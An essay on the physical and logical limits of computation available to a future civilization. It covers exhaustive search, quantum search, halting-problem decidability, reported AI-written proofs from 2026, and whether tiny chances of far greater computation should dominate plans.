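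Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, estimate the limit on future computation by assuming that dark energy stays constant. Machines sent out at nearly the speed of light could turn distant matter into radiation and beam it home, but only from the nearest eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion of space would stretch the radiation on its way back, leaving about an eighth of its energy. The civilization would collect about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, enough to erase 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits at the lowest temperature that such a universe allows. The horizon's area limits the information the region could hold to about 3 × 10¹²² bits, roughly 200 times the number the civilization could erase.

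These exponents are less certain than they look, because energy alone does not limit computing speed. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed quantum systems that carry out any number of operations while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. Jordan still thinks unlimited speed is unlikely, because computing speed is limited if there is a maximum signal speed and a maximum density of bits.

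Krauss and Starkman's figure counts erased bits, and a reversible computer could take many steps per erasure. It would still have to erase some bits, because errors occur at some rate ε per step and correcting them means erasing about ε log₂(1/ε) bits per step (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*). With one error in 10²⁰ steps, the energy for 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ erasures would power about 2 × 10¹³⁸ steps.

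### The largest exhaustive search

Performing 10¹⁸ times as many operations lets a civilization search only about 60 more bits by trying every possibility, because each additional bit doubles the work. The table assumes one operation per try. Its first row uses Reilly and Lloyd's figure of about 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's electronic computers.

| Computer | Operations | Longest string it could search exhaustively |
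|---|---|---|
| All of today's computers, one year | 3 × 10²⁸ | About 95 bits |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, one year | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | About 193 bits |
| Planetary computer, ten billion years | 3 × 10⁵⁹ | About 197 bits |
| Observable universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | About 399 bits |
| Reversible computer with one error in 10²⁰ steps | 2 × 10¹³⁸ | About 459 bits |

Using the whole observable universe instead of one planet merely doubles the length of the string.

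Quantum computers could do better with Grover's search method, which needs about √N steps to find one item among N. With 10¹²⁰ steps, that extends the limit to nearly 800 bits. But the steps must run one after another, which would take about 10⁶⁹ years even at one step per Planck time, usually taken as the shortest meaningful interval. Dividing the search among M quantum computers makes it only √M times as fast, so a search that had to finish within ten billion years would reach about 600 bits.

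A halting oracle would get past this limit with about one query per bit. A civilization without one could often find very good solutions, and sometimes prove them optimal by a clever argument, but it could not fall back on checking every possibility. The same limit would keep its rivals from finding a 1,000-bit key by brute force. One-time pads would be safe whatever methods anyone discovered.

### What is lost for good

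Even with unlimited time and memory, no method could determine, for any given program, whether it halts, and no machine could make exactly the choices that AIXI's formula specifies. The civilization could still use a version of AIXI restricted to short, fast programs.

The civilization would also know only the first few Busy Beaver numbers. It might prove which six-state machine is the champion, and axioms stronger than ZFC could settle further cases, but no program can produce a correct list of axioms that settles them all.

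### How often can ordinary programs decide halting?

Two theorems about how easy it is to predict halting for most programs give less reason to dismiss these losses than their titles suggest.

In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) show that an ordinary program can decide halting in nearly all cases for one type of Turing machine. This type has a tape with a left end, and the machine crashes if its head moves past that end. In a randomly chosen machine with many states, nearly every early step leads to a state the machine has not used before, so the head moves left or right as if by coin toss. Such a random walk eventually passes the left end with probability one, so almost all the machines crash before they do anything interesting.

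The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions. For that type, Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that halting is easy to decide for about 13.5% of machines, because those machines' tables contain no instruction to halt. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* proves a contrary result for efficient programming languages, in which a program is never more than a fixed number of bits longer than its equivalent in any other language. In these languages, every method of deciding halting fails on at least some fixed fraction of programs once the programs are long enough.

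In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay calculate how long to wait before concluding that a program will probably run forever. Their probabilities depend on an assumed distribution of running times. They also prove, without that assumption, that if an N-bit program is still running after about 2^(2N) steps, it can stop only at a time with an unusually short description. Such times are rare, but this doesn't make halting improbable. A program might well stop after exactly 10^(10^100) steps, a number that takes only a few symbols to write.

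The waiting time is also too long for most interesting programs. With 10¹²⁰ operations, a civilization could wait 2^(2N) steps only for programs of up to about 200 bits. Calude and Stay cite a 3,484-bit program for Goldbach's conjecture, and even the table of the recent 21-state machine takes about 270 bits. Calude and Stay acknowledge that the waiting time depends on the choice of machine, since a contrived one could encode a program for the Riemann hypothesis in one bit and make the wait absurdly short.

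### Famous questions that needed no oracle

The programs people care about are not random, so the record on real questions is better evidence. In November 2026, ordinary computers settled several famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, which is Π₁, and two with a harder logical form.

Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The determinant and the permanent are both sums of products of a matrix's entries, but half the terms in the determinant have minus signs. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant, but the theorem establishes that no method for the permanent keeps the number of additions and multiplications below some fixed power of the matrix's size. As stated, this is a Π₂ claim: for every proposed power, there is a matrix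 size at which that power is too small.

A day later, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Sophie Huiberts described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The conjecture was that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a many-sided, high-dimensional solid, where "short" again means below some fixed power of the solid's size. A disproof has to show that for every proposed power, some solid violates the bound, which is also a Π₂ statement. The same release included a method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a list of linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the method takes does not depend on how many digits the data have.

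Answering the VP and Hirsch questions directly would have required a second-level oracle. AI systems answered both with a tiny fraction of 10¹²⁰ operations because short enough proofs existed. This evidence is encouraging but selective, since the successes include only questions whose proofs could be found. P versus NP and Antihydra are still open, and nobody knows how many natural questions have no proof of manageable length.

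The lack of an oracle would probably make little difference to a civilization for everyday purposes. Good designs rarely have to be the best possible, engineers can choose programs they know how to verify, and many forecasts fail for lack of data. The lack would matter most for hard searches with no useful structure, and for reaching certainty about questions that no available proof can settle.

### Should a small chance of more computation dominate?

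Even a civilization that was almost sure of these limits might base its plans on the chance that they are wrong. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-trillion probability to physics that allows 10²⁰⁰ operations instead of 10¹²⁰. If value is proportional to computation, the unlikely case adds 10¹⁸⁸ operations to the expected total, 10⁶⁸ times as many as the likely case.

In a related argument, Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) suggested that even the value lost by leaving the stars' resources unused could be small compared with what is at stake in universes with far more computing power, which might be running simulations of ours. Our descendants might escape from a simulation into such a universe, or persuade its inhabitants to let them out. If some universes contain halting oracles, our decisions might determine some of the oracles' answers. Dai proposed that a future superintelligence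 should spend part of our universe's resources investigating these possibilities if it judged this wise.

David Manheim and Anders Sandberg (2021) argue in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* that our decisions can create only finite value, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The speed of light limits the region we can affect, and a finite region can hold only finite information, so physical beings can distinguish only finitely many outcomes.

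This doesn't refute Dai, whose argument concerns exactly the cases that their condition sets aside. The dispute is about how much weight to give those cases, and multiplying probability by value doesn't work well here. A hypothesis that takes n bits to state can involve a payoff that grows with n as fast as the Busy Beaver numbers do. If its probability falls only by about half for each extra bit, the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink, and the expected total is infinite. Every plan with some chance of such payoffs then looks equally good, so we can't use the calculation to choose between them. A limit on how much any outcome can matter would solve this problem, but would also weaken the case for letting remote possibilities dominate.

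A civilization could take Dai's possibilities seriously without settling the dispute. If it used a millionth of its 10¹²⁰ operations to look for better physics or signs of a simulation, the search would get 10¹¹⁴ operations and 99.9999% of the total would remain for everything else. The dispute would matter only if someone proposed giving up a large share of a nearly certain future for a tiny chance of a much bigger one.
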